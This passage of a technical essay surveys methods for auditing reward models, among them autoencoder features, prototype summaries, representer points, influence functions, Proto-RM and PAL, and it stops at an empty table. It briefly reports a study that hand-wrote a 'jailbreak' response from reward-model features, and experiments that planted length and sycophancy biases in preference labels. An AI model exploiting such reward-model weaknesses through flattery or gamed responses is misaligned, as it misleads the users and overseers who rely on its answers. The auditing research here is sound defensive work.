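The selected directions are almost as accurate as the full representation. But random directions, which have no meaning, come within 1.4 to 2.9 points of them, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on finding meaningful features. The selected directions did slightly better than the full representation when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter training data for a language model (79.9% against 78.7% on the safety task).

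Liu and colleagues took their labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that describes autoencoder features. They reported that four of the top ten features for the truthfulness task concern the correctness of statements. The one labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks" clearly does, but "concluding or summarizing statements" seems doubtful. Their reward head is also a small neural network rather than a weighted sum, so a feature has no single weight for an auditor to read.

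SARM and SparseRM are both new reward models. The earlier *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) is closer to an audit of an existing one. The researchers trained autoencoders on a preference model (another name for a reward model) with 7 billion parameters, looked for the features that most raised or lowered the reward, and used them to write a "jailbreak" response by hand.

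### Descriptions drawn from preferences or principles

An analyst can also start from the human choices and look for properties of the responses that predict them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this with sparse autoencoders and distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones people express in it. A dataset in which both responses always have the same tone can't reveal a preference about tone. *What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that a small number of readable features explains most of the preferences across seven datasets. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which takes the same approach to six datasets, puts the number at five to ten concepts per dataset, such as "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress preference data into written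 principles instead.

If five to ten concepts are really enough, a readable summary is plausible. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) gives an idea of what such a list looks like. It measures the strength of named traits in three collections of human preferences, with positive numbers where people favour the trait:

| A response that | MultiPref | Arena data | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
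| is more concise | −0.29 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| is more polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

These numbers describe people's choices, and a reward model can differ from the people it learned from. Verbosity has a positive strength in all three collections, but the four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, which were trained on curated data, tended to score short answers higher. A description of the preference data also cannot show the values that a reward model inherits from its original language model. Features from the data are good candidates for a summary, but their weights have to come from the reward model's scores.

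Gaebler and colleagues derived their features from Anthropic's constitution rather than from preference data. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the constitution into rubric items and revised the list repeatedly. The list had to cover a broad range of behaviour, and each item had to describe a single behaviour that a grader could judge, with a higher score always meaning more of it. Only the weights came from preferences, which were rankings by AI models. The sycophancy weight was positive with Gemma's rankings, near zero with Qwen's and negative with GPT-OSS's, so the same feature revealed a fault in Gemma's rankings but not in the other two sets.

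A single response rarely shows whether agreement is sincere, so to score sycophancy, the grader also receives fresh responses to versions of the prompt without the user's opinion, and scores whether the substance changes. This method is worth copying. It takes more compute than grading one response, but it measures sycophancy much more closely than an "agreement" feature does. On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, the rubric reward based on Gemma or Qwen agreed with established neural reward models about as often as those models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS and on the other evaluations.

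### How labels mislead

Some of the best evidence on autoencoder labels comes from language models rather than reward models. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers trained on autoencoder features with classifiers trained on the raw representation, across 113 yes-or-no tasks. Adding the autoencoder classifiers to the standard ones gave no consistent improvement, even with scarce data or unbalanced classes. The autoencoders date from 2023 and 2024. The newer designs were only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant.

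They also checked individual labels. One feature distinguished places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUC of 0.989. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Its automatic label, "names of researchers and scientific authors", was wrong. Another feature, labelled as mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. That label fit the English examples but was wrong as a general description. This kind of error is harder to notice than the first, because reading more English examples would only confirm the label.

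A label can also describe the examples accurately but be wrong about the cause. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on 1,000 pieces of reasoning that had earned a high reward and 1,000 that had earned a low one. A selected subset of its features separated the two groups cleanly. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that these features mostly detect whether a solution is complete, so labelling them "good reasoning" would be misleading. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward pieces and 69% of the low-reward ones, and the median lengths were 1,211 and 453 words. A classifier using only the length, whether the reasoning block was closed and whether there was a boxed answer reached an AUC of 0.70, with a wide margin of error. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.75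 on new examples.

This is a small preprint with single runs, and its rewards came from reasoning tasks rather than a model of human preferences. Still, the same doubt applies to SARM's "calculations and programming" feature, which could be responding partly to the boxed answers in its examples. Removing the boxes from those examples and rescoring them would help show whether it is.

The problem can arise without an autoencoder. Suppose a reward model gives one point for a boxed answer and nothing for the quality of the reasoning, and the responses have the proportions that Nagilla and colleagues found. An analyst who fits a summary with "good reasoning" as its only feature will give it a weight of 0.99 − 0.69 = 0.30 points. The model doesn't reward good reasoning, even though the label is accurate and the fit is real. Adding the boxed answer as a second feature would reduce that weight to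 zero, but the analyst would have to think of adding it.

### Omitted features or doubtful labels

In an experiment, Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to preference labels for job recommendations. Language models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the rubric reward changed little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but no item records which gender a recommendation favours, so the reward had no direct way to learn the stereotype. This omission is an advantage in a new reward model, but a summary fitted to the biased reward model with the same features could hardly reproduce its stereotyped choices, which would appear only as unexplained error.

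Using tens of thousands of discovered features makes such an omission less likely but gives the auditor too many labels to check. A SARM score can draw on 192 active features. If one label in twenty were wrong, a typical response would have nine or ten false descriptions, with nothing to distinguish them from the correct ones.

The sensible compromise is probably to start with a short list of named features, measure how often the summary disagrees with the reward model, and use discovered features to look for a pattern in the disagreements. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a related check, comparing a reward direction learned from the Skywork model's representations with the directions of eleven named concepts and testing each match against 10,000 random directions. Beating chance is a low bar here, so an auditor also needs to know how much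 of the reward direction each concept accounts for. In 4,096 dimensions the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, so a concept with a cosine of 0.06 would beat nearly all of the random directions while accounting for less than half a percent of the reward direction's squared length.

### When prototypes improve on a plain list

SARM is a plain weighted list of features, and its benchmark score is a reason to doubt the case for prototypes. If adding up separately weighted features can predict preferences that well, it isn't obvious what measuring similarity to examples would add.

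Whether the weighted sum needs interactions depends partly on the number of features. With 65,500 features, a combination such as "agrees with the user and is wrong" can have its own feature, and the sum then needs no interactions. A list of ten general attributes is too short to include such combinations, so prototypes are most useful with short lists.

Better features can also remove the need for prototypes. Gaebler and colleagues score excessively harsh feedback and excessively soft feedback as two separate items. On a single scale from harsh to soft, a plain list of weights could not represent a preference for the middle, just as it could not represent the preference for medium-length responses. With two items, two negative weights are enough. Likewise, their sycophancy item directly measures what would otherwise be an interaction between agreement and correctness. Prototypes then have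 an advantage only for patterns that nobody thought to write a feature for.

If the prototypes are real responses, a reader can also use them to check the labels, for example by seeing the bar joke beside "derogatory and offensive" and judging whether the label fits. But a plain list can include examples too, as Zhang and colleagues' did, so this is a reason to show examples, not to compute scores from them.

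Prototypes give the auditor much more to read. With ten features, a plain list has ten numbers, while a summary with five prototypes has 65: ten feature weights, five prototype values and fifty feature scores. It seems reasonable to fit both to the same features and compare them on held-out preference pairs. If they reproduce the reward model's choices about equally often, the auditor should get the list. If the prototypes do clearly better, the auditor should first read the pairs where only the prototype summary predicts the reward model's choice, since these are likely to contain the interaction that the list missed.

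## Extracting prototypes from a trained reward model

After choosing the features, an analyst still has to find the prototypes, their values and the feature weights. No published example exists for a language reward model, so the procedure below combines methods that researchers developed separately and tested mostly on classifiers.

1. Collect responses. Generate several responses to each of a few thousand prompts, and include responses from language models trained against the reward model if there are any. A kind of response that is missing from this pool can't become a prototype.
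2. Score them with the reward model, and keep only the differences between responses to the same prompt. Eight responses to one prompt give 28 differences.
3. Encode each response as a list of features, and rescale every feature to the same spread.
4. Select a small number of responses, perhaps ten, as prototypes.
5. Fit the prototype values and feature weights to the score differences.
6. Test the summary on pairs from prompts that played no part in steps 4 and 5. Splitting the data by pair instead would let the same response appear in both the fitting and the test.

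Step 5 minimises the sum, over all pairs of responses a and b to the same prompt, of

[r(a) − r(b) − Σₖ vₖ (sₖ(a) − sₖ(b))]²

where r is the reward model's score, vₖ the value of prototype k and sₖ(a) the similarity of response a to that prototype. If the feature weights are fixed, this is ordinary linear regression. The feature weights are harder to fit because they sit inside the exponential that computes similarity, so different starting points can lead to different answers. A penalty on large prototype values discourages the solutions described earlier, in which huge values of opposite sign imitate a straight line.

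Steps 4 and 5 also depend on each other, because selecting prototypes requires a distance and the distance depends on the feature weights. The simplest solution is to select the prototypes with equal weights and fit the weights afterwards. Most published work concerns step 4.

### Choosing prototypes that cover the data

One approach is to pick examples that together resemble the whole pool. In 2016, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, introduced a method called MMD-critic, after the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections of data differ. For m prototypes z and n data points x, *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) gives it as

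MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(zᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where k is a similarity such as the exponential in the scoring formula. The first term is large when the prototypes resemble each other, so it discourages duplicates. The middle term is large when they resemble the data, and the last doesn't depend on the prototypes. MMD-critic starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the data point that lowers the total most.

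Kim and colleagues argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset, so their method also returns "criticisms", cases the prototypes represent badly. It finds them with a witness function, the average similarity of a case to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on choosing which data to label, reports that people in Kim and colleagues' pilot study classified examples most accurately when they saw both prototypes and criticisms.

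MMD-critic counts every prototype equally. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, give each one a weight of its own, which may not be negative. These are neither feature weights nor prototype values, so call them coverage weights, c. ProtoDash looks for at most m prototypes that maximise

Σⱼ cⱼ μⱼ − ½ Σᵢⱼ cᵢ cⱼ Kᵢⱼ, with every cⱼ ≥ 0

where μⱼ is the average similarity of candidate j to the data and Kᵢⱼ the similarity between candidates i and j. At each step it computes

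gⱼ = μⱼ − Σᵢ Kⱼᵢ cᵢ

for every remaining candidate, adds the one with the largest gⱼ, and recalculates all the coverage weights. The quantity gⱼ is the gradient of the objective. It is also the witness function with learned weights, so the next prototype is always the case that the existing ones underrepresent most.

Suppose 70% of the responses in a pool are concise correct answers, 25% are padded correct answers and 5% are flattering incorrect answers. Two responses have a similarity of 1 if they belong to the same group and 0.1 otherwise.

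| Candidate | g at the start | g after one prototype | g after two prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise correct answer | 0.730 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded correct answer | 0.325 | 0.252 | 0 |
| Flattering error | 0.145 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

ProtoDash picks a concise answer and then a padded one, with coverage weights of about 0.70 and 0.25. A third prototype would be a flattering error with a weight of 0.05. MMD-critic picks the same first two, but its prototypes all count equally, so its third would be another concise answer to reflect the size of that group.

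ProtoDash is guaranteed to find prototypes that achieve at least a fraction 1 − e^(−¾κγ) of the best possible value of the objective. Here κ is the ratio of the objective's smallest to its largest curvature over small sets of prototypes, and γ measures how close the objective comes to having diminishing returns, where each added prototype helps less than the one before. The guaranteed fraction is 53% if both equal 1, but less than 1% if both equal 0.1. Near-duplicates in the pool push κ towards zero, and chatbot responses to the same prompt are often near-duplicates, so the guarantee is probably weak here. But in practice, Gurumoorthy and colleagues found the results virtually indistinguishable from those of a slower method with a stronger guarantee.

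Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra (2021), in *SPOT*, use optimal transport instead, which measures the least total distance over which one would have to move the data to pile it up on the prototypes. Their objective for a set of prototypes P reduces to

f(P) = Σⱼ qⱼ max(i in P) Sᵢⱼ

where qⱼ is the weight of data point j, normally 1/n, and the similarity Sᵢⱼ is a constant minus the distance. Each response counts only towards its most similar prototype, and a prototype's coverage weight is the share of responses that it attracts. An auditor can therefore open any prototype and read the responses behind it. When the prototypes come from the dataset they represent, the method is the same as k-medoids, a standard form of clustering whose cluster centres are real data points.

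Adding prototypes one at a time, choosing the best each time, achieves at least 63% of the maximum f. This guarantee is weaker for distance, because f is a constant minus the average distance. If the constant is 1 and the best prototypes lie at an average distance of 0.1, the maximum f is 0.9, and the guarantee allows an f as low as 0.57, which means an average distance of 0.43.

### Coverage of the data is not an explanation of the model

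None of these three objectives refers to the reward model, so replacing it with one that has the opposite preferences would leave the selected prototypes unchanged. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, lists MMD-critic and ProtoDash among methods for summarising data. A coverage weight of 0.70 means that concise answers are common, not that the model scores them highly. Computing similarity on the reward model's representation helps only a little, because the representation can encode much information that the reward head ignores.

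This can go wrong in the example above. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point to both kinds of correct answer and 3 to flattering errors. An analyst takes ProtoDash's first two prototypes, the concise and the padded answer, and fits their values in step 5. The best fit is −2.22 for each. Correct answers then score −2.44 and flattering errors −0.44, which preserves the 2-point difference. The summary reproduces every preference of the reward model, but it shows the auditor two good answers with negative values and no flattering errors.

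Using the reward model's scores to select prototypes avoids the problem in this example. At each step, an analyst could add the response that most improves the fit to the score differences. The analyst would pick a flattering error first, because with a value of +2.22 it reproduces all the differences by itself. With thousands of candidates, however, some unusual response may fit well by chance.

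ProtoDash can represent one dataset with examples from a different one, so the analyst could also take the highest-scoring of eight responses to each prompt and find prototypes for those winners. If 5% of all responses are flattering errors and the reward model always scores them above other responses, they make up 34% of the winners. ProtoDash then picks a concise answer first and a flattering error second. Nobody seems to have tried this on a reward model, but it takes little compute and directs the prototypes to the responses that best-of-N selection would produce.

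In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) group images by how much each of an image classifier's internal features contributed to the classification, rather than by how active the feature was. They fit several bell-shaped clusters to each class and show the image nearest each centre. Some prototypes revealed shortcuts, such as recognising cats by the cartons they sat in and dogs by tennis balls. Others revealed labelling errors, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat".

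If the reward head is linear, an analyst could multiply each entry of the head's input vector by its weight and cluster responses by these products. However, Nadaf's results are a reason not to treat the products as a measure of importance.

*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) selects examples by how firmly the model classifies them. It tests this with an adversarial attack, which makes small changes to an image's pixels to alter its classification. Prototypes are images whose classification stays the same after ten steps of the attack, and criticisms are images whose classification changes after one. In a study of how well the examples conveyed a class, this selection scored 57.06, compared with 50.64 for MMD-critic. The equivalent for a reward model would be to separate preferences that stay the same after small edits to the responses from those that change.

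### Adding feature importance to the objective

The most recent work on selection informed by the model is by Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*. They explain random forests, which are classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees, on six datasets with 7 to 31 features each. Two items count as close if they often end up in the same leaves of the forest's trees, so the distance itself comes from the model. Their method then chooses prototypes to minimise

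Σᵢ min(p in P) [d(xᵢ, p) + β · fi(xᵢ, p)]

The first term is the k-medoids objective. The second term, fi, measures how much the same features mattered in classifying both the item and its prototype, and β sets the weight of this term.

Because the method minimises the total, the second term penalises a prototype that relies on the same features as the items around it. Karolczak and Stefanowski chose this sign to spread the prototypes over more of the features that the forest uses. To explain a single decision, they instead highlight the features that matter for both the item and its nearest prototype. For one apple in a fruit-quality dataset, these were size, sweetness and ripeness, out of seven features.

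Fidelity is how often the class of a new item's nearest prototype matched the forest's prediction for that item. The table shows the results for one of the three selection algorithms, which fixes the number of prototypes per class. Tree SHAP and Tree Interpreter are two ways of measuring feature importance.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Prototypes, distance only | With Tree SHAP | With Tree Interpreter |
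|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple quality | 80.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Australian rain | 93.2% | 95.6% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Breast cancer | 93.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes | 89.0% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Passenger satisfaction | 89.4% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Wine quality | 65.5% | 79.8% | 86.7% | 82.9% |

Feature importance seems to help here, but the other two algorithms did worse with it on several datasets. Across all three algorithms and both importance measures, fidelity was higher than in the distance-only version in 15 of 36 comparisons, lower in 15 and the same in 6. Karolczak and Stefanowski report a positive trend with p ≈ 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also chose their settings to maximise fidelity on the test data, and the version with feature importance has more settings to tune. Overall, the extra term appears to change which features the prototypes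 display, with no consistent effect on fidelity.

The prototypes' comparison with logistic regression was uneven, because the prototypes used a distance taken from inside the forest, while logistic regression had only the raw features. The prototypes' lead is therefore weaker evidence against a plain list of feature weights than it looks. A comparison on a reward model would be uneven in the same way if the prototypes used the model's representation and the list used ten named attributes. Karolczak and Stefanowski did not test whether the prototypes help people, and they describe doing so as crucial future work.

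### An exact sum over the training pairs

The preference pairs that trained a reward model are another source of prototypes. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) showed that under certain conditions a classifier's output is exactly a weighted sum of similarities to its training examples. With a small change, the derivation also works for preference pairs.

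Let u be the weights of the reward head, as before, and let Δᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ be the representation of the preferred response in pair i minus that of the rejected one. Suppose that training the head minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on large weights:

(1/n) Σᵢ −log sigmoid(u·Δᵢ) + λ|u|²

At the minimum the gradient is zero. Writing Pᵢ = sigmoid(u·Δᵢ) for the probability that the model gives to the person's actual choice, this means

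−(1/n) Σᵢ (1 − Pᵢ) Δᵢ + 2λu = 0

and therefore

u = Σᵢ αᵢ Δᵢ, with αᵢ = (1 − Pᵢ) / (2λn)

The score of any new response with representation h is then, up to the constant b,

u·h = Σᵢ αᵢ (hᵢ⁺·h − hᵢ⁻·h)

Each training pair supplies two prototypes, the preferred response with value +αᵢ and the rejected response with value −αᵢ. A response's similarity to a prototype is the inner product of their representations. This is an imperfect measure of resemblance because it also grows with the vectors' lengths.

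The result requires a linear reward head, a squared penalty with λ above zero, and a head trained until the gradient is zero. The layers below can be anything, since the derivation treats the representations as fixed. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note that the final layer's gradient has rarely reached zero when training ends. Usually one has to freeze the rest of the network and train the final layer further, which changes the model being explained.

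For a finished model, Yeh and colleagues instead train a copy of the last layer to match the original's outputs. With preference pairs, if qᵢ is the original reward model's probability for the recorded choice and Pᵢ is the copy's, the same steps give αᵢ = (qᵢ − Pᵢ) / (2λn), which can be negative. They tried their version on the image classifier VGG-16. It took less than a minute, and the reconstructed outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the actual ones. The sum gives the copy's outputs exactly, so it matches the original's outputs only as closely as the copy does.

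Exactness also proves less than it seems to. The Skywork model's representation has 4,096 entries, so almost any 4,096 preference pairs can reproduce its reward head exactly, given suitable weights. With 80,000 pairs, infinitely many sets of weights can do so. Yeh and colleagues' weights differ from the others in their connection to training.

### Why ten examples are not enough for an exact sum

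An auditor can't read 80,000 pairs, and the sum is no longer exact if terms are dropped. Suppose the ten largest terms each favour response a over response b by 0.02 points, and each of the other 79,990 favours b by 0.00001. The ten pairs together favour a by 0.2 points, but the rest favour b by about 0.8, so the reward model scores b higher by about 0.6. All ten examples therefore favour the response that the model scores lower. A slight bias shared by thousands of labellers would produce this pattern. Refitting the values of the ten pairs may reduce the error, but the result is a fitted summary and is no longer exact.

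The largest weights also tend to go to unrepresentative pairs. In the formula for a head trained directly on human choices, αᵢ is proportional to 1 − Pᵢ. This factor is 0.05 when the model gives the human's choice a 95% probability, and 18 times as large, 0.9, when the model gives it 10%. The top of the list therefore contains the choices that the model failed to learn, many of which are probably labelling errors.

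This makes the weights useful for cleaning data. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse images, then inspected the images with the largest weights first. This found about as many wrong labels as influence functions, a slower and better-known method. But a list of probable mistakes doesn't describe well what a reward model has learned to reward.

Looking only at the last layer is a further limitation. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that some deliberate corruptions of training data are visible only in a network's first layer. They also quote later work in which Yeh and other researchers call last-layer representations "too reductive".

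### Tracing a bias to preference pairs

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to reward models. The influence of pair i on a validation set, a separate collection of pairs with trusted labels, is

I(i) = −∇L_valᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on pair i, ∇L_val the gradient of the loss on the validation set, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the validation set. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is out of the question for a large model, so they approximate it and compress each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000.

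They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on 15,000 preference pairs, after changing 6.56% of the labels to favour long responses or 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. To find the altered labels, they used one validation set in which the preferred responses were concise and another in which the preferred responses were helpful without being sycophantic. Influence detected the length bias with an AUC of 0.8 and the sycophancy bias with an AUC of 0.711, while other scoring methods reached about 0.6.

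They then searched the dataset with its original labels for length bias. Human annotators judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. This is good evidence that the method finds real errors in preference data.

The method is less helpful for discovering an unknown bias, because the auditor must design the validation set to reveal it. An auditor who has not thought of length would have no reason to collect concise responses. When Min and colleagues took the validation set from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620. But 50 well-chosen validation pairs were enough, so someone who has the training data can test a particular suspicion fairly easily.

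Influence identifies pairs that pushed the model towards a bias, whereas a prototype value shows how the finished model scores responses of a certain kind. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that summing the influences of related examples tends to underestimate their joint effect, so a bias spread over many pairs is easy to miss with influence too.

### Choosing a handful of influential examples

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, study how to choose a short list of examples from a long ranking. They used three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, not reward models. For each of 1,000 outputs, they ranked about 86,600 training examples by estimated influence and selected a few in various ways. They tested how well a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients reconstructed the output's gradient.

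Their score is in decibels. At 0 dB, the reconstruction is no better than guessing zero for every entry of the gradient, and each 10 dB below that means ten times the squared error. The results for ten examples, using the same approximation of influence that Min and colleagues build on, were:

| Selection | Score |
|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.87 dB |
| Influence and coverage combined equally | −20.26 dB |
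| Random | −2.57 dB |
| Least influential | −0.14 dB |

The ten most influential examples did far worse than ten random ones. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the top of a ranking contains outliers that are influential for every output, along with near-duplicates. They cite earlier work for the near-duplicates and give one case in which the selected examples had very similar prompts, but they don't measure how often this happens.

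The measure may explain part of the gap. The weights in the average can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the reconstruction can't scale down examples with large gradients. Examples with tiny gradients give an average near zero, and so a score near 0 dB, without explaining anything. Schoenegger and Roth also compared the score with the effect of further training on the selected examples. The correlation was 0.09 over the full range and 0.58 among selections above 0 dB. Every row of the table is below 0 dB, so the table is weak evidence that random examples make better explanations.

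Selecting examples by the words they share with the prompt and output did much better. The ten with the most overlap scored 22.24 dB, and combining overlap with coverage raised this to 30.00 dB. The coverage part rewards a selection when every candidate has a similar example in it, which is the same objective SPOT maximises.

This suggests choosing prototypes in step 4 by both coverage and importance to the reward model, since coverage alone can miss a rare but highly rewarded kind of response and importance alone can fill the summary with unusual responses. It also suggests a quick check, in which the analyst repeats step 5 with several sets of randomly chosen responses as prototypes. If those summaries predict the held-out pairs as well as the original summary does, the selection method has added nothing to fidelity.

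## Reward models built with prototypes inside

A summary fitted to a finished reward model can always disagree with it. A developer can avoid this by building a reward model that uses the prototypes to compute every score, so that there is no separate summary. Two designs for language models, Proto-RM and PAL, work this way, although both were built for purposes other than auditing.

### How Proto-RM computes a score

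In *Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted to train reward models on fewer human judgements. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a language model against a reward model.) They started from GPT-J, a language model released in 2021.

1. The network turns each prompt and response into a representation.
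2. Each "chosen" prototype starts as the average representation of two randomly selected responses that people preferred. Each "rejected" prototype starts as the average of two that people rejected.
3. During training, if a response lies further than a threshold from every existing prototype, it becomes a new prototype.
4. A weighted average of the prototypes replaces the response's own representation, and closer prototypes count for more.
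5. A linear layer turns that average into a score. Training on preference pairs then adjusts the whole network, including the prototypes.

In step 3, the published threshold is

λ = 2σ log[α / (1 + ρ/σ)^(D/2)]

where σ is the variance of a cluster, ρ the spread of the cluster centres, D the number of dimensions and α a setting that controls how readily new clusters form. With the reported α of 0.1 this is always negative, which would turn every response into a prototype, so the formula is probably missing a minus sign.

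The average in step 4 is

e′ = Σₖ πₖ pₖ, with πₖ = exp(−d(e, pₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(e, pⱼ))

where e is the response's representation, pₖ a prototype and d usually the squared distance. The shares πₖ add up to 1. If the linear layer has weights u, its output is Σₖ πₖ (u·pₖ) plus a constant, so every prototype has a prototype value vₖ = u·pₖ. Writing sₖ for the similarity exp(−d(e, pₖ)), the score is

score = Σₖ vₖ sₖ / Σₖ sₖ + constant

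This is the scoring formula of a prototype summary with equal feature weights, divided by the total similarity. The division makes a large difference far from the prototypes, where the score of an ordinary summary approaches zero. Suppose one response has squared distances of 0 and 4 from two prototypes, and another has squared distances of 100 and 104. Both get shares of 98% and 2%, and so the same score, although the second response resembles neither prototype, so an auditor should look at the distances as well as the shares.

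The division also means that no response can score higher than the best prototype. That limits how far a language model can raise its reward, but a nonsensical response can still come close to the maximum if the best prototype is its nearest.

It is unclear how the published algorithm handles new responses. The algorithm compares each response only with prototypes of its own class, which requires knowing whether people preferred that response, and a new response has no such label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues write that the mix of chosen and rejected prototypes nearby determines the class, but the algorithm has no step that does this.

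### What Proto-RM's results show

Proto-RM was tested on three sets of preference pairs: answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web; synthetic instructions and responses; and summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each reward model predicted.

| Reward model | Share of training data | WebGPT | Synthetic | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 57.5 | 99.0 | 65.4 |
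| Proto-RM | 5% | 58.9 | 99.4 | 67.7 |
| Ordinary | 10% | 58.9 | 99.1 | 66.5 |
| Proto-RM | 10% | 59.3 | 99.7 | 67.8 |
| Ordinary | 20% | 58.4 | 99.5 | 67.5 |
| Proto-RM | 20% | 60.6 | 99.8 | 68.7 |
| Ordinary | 100% | 60.2 | 99.9 | 68.9 |

Proto-RM was more accurate than an ordinary reward model in every comparison at equal data, by 0.4 to 2.3 points. With a fifth of the data it roughly matched an ordinary model trained on all of it, but the ordinary model gained only 0.4 to 1.8 points from the other four fifths. The results suggest that passing every score through prototypes need not reduce accuracy, at least on a model of GPT-J's generation.

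Zhang, Wang and colleagues mention interpretability only when reviewing earlier work and never test it, so their work is not evidence that anyone can read the prototypes. Five people took part in an evaluation, but they rated text from a language model trained against the reward model and did not examine the prototypes.

None of the prototypes corresponds to a piece of text that someone could read, because most start as an average of two responses and training then moves them. For example, averaging a very long answer with a very short one gives a point of medium length, unlike either answer.

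*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fix for agents that learn by trial and error. The method replaces each learned vector with the nearest real example from the training data, fixes those examples as the prototypes, and then fits the part of the network that chooses actions. People inspecting the agent see the same examples that the computation uses. Displaying the training response nearest to each Proto-RM prototype would be weaker, because the score would still depend on the original vector. A developer could instead put the real response's representation into the formula, refit the linear layer and measure how much accuracy falls.

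### PAL's prototypes are kinds of people

An ordinary reward model treats disagreement between people as noise around one shared ranking. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, start instead from the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each person has an ideal point a and tends to prefer whichever response lies closer to it:

P(x preferred to y) = h(|y − a|² − |x − a|²)

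Here h is an increasing function that gives 50% when the two distances are equal. If h is the sigmoid, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the negative squared distance as the score. The model suits matters of taste, such as a preference for medium-length answers.

Learning a separate ideal point for everyone would take many judgements from each person. PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, learns K prototypes from everybody's data and describes person i as a mixture of them:

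aᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖ pₖ, with every wᵢₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wᵢₖ = 1

A learned mapping f transforms both the responses and the ideal points before PAL measures the distance. In a second version, PAL-B, the ideal depends on the prompt q. A learned function gₖ for each prototype turns the prompt into a direction, and the score is

f(x) · Σₖ wᵢₖ gₖ(q)

The reward equals a weighted average of K separate scores, f(x)·gₖ(q), so each prototype is a complete reward model for an imaginary person. Suppose the first prototype scores a long summary 2 points higher than a short one, while the second scores the short one 1 point higher. For someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the long summary scores 1.1 points higher and has a 75% chance of being preferred.

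The weights are easy to read, but they describe the person, not what each type rewards. An auditor can learn that someone is 70% the first type without learning whether that type rewards flattery. To find out, the auditor would have to audit K reward models instead of one. Chen and colleagues call the framework interpretable, but they don't test that claim with people.

The main advantage of the mixture is that each person needs to supply little data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in the conference version of *PAL* that, for a linear f, the number of judgements needed per person grows with K, not with the number of dimensions D. The simple form of this result assumes that the number of people is at least of order D², which is about 17 million for a representation with 4,096 entries, ignoring constants. In practice far fewer people can be enough. On Reddit summaries, PAL used ten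 judgements to place each new person and then predicted 91.6% of their other choices, compared with 92.8% for people already in the training data. A rival method that doesn't adapt to newcomers scored 91.1% on known people and 54.6% on new ones.

However, the preferences in that test were artificial. One group always preferred the longer summary and the other the shorter, so PAL only had to recover two opposite rules about a single feature. On a large collection of real choices between images, Chen and colleagues beat the previous best model even with one prototype. They suggest that the instructions given to raters had removed most of the disagreement. A mixture also can't represent anyone whose ideal lies outside the range the prototypes span.

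### PAL on real conversations

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) ran an independent comparison on real disagreements in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They used preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and from PRISM, a collection of conversations with people around the world focused on values and controversial topics. They kept people with at least five preference pairs and dropped the pairs on which five AI judges all agreed. The table gives accuracy for reward models built on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

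| Reward model | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
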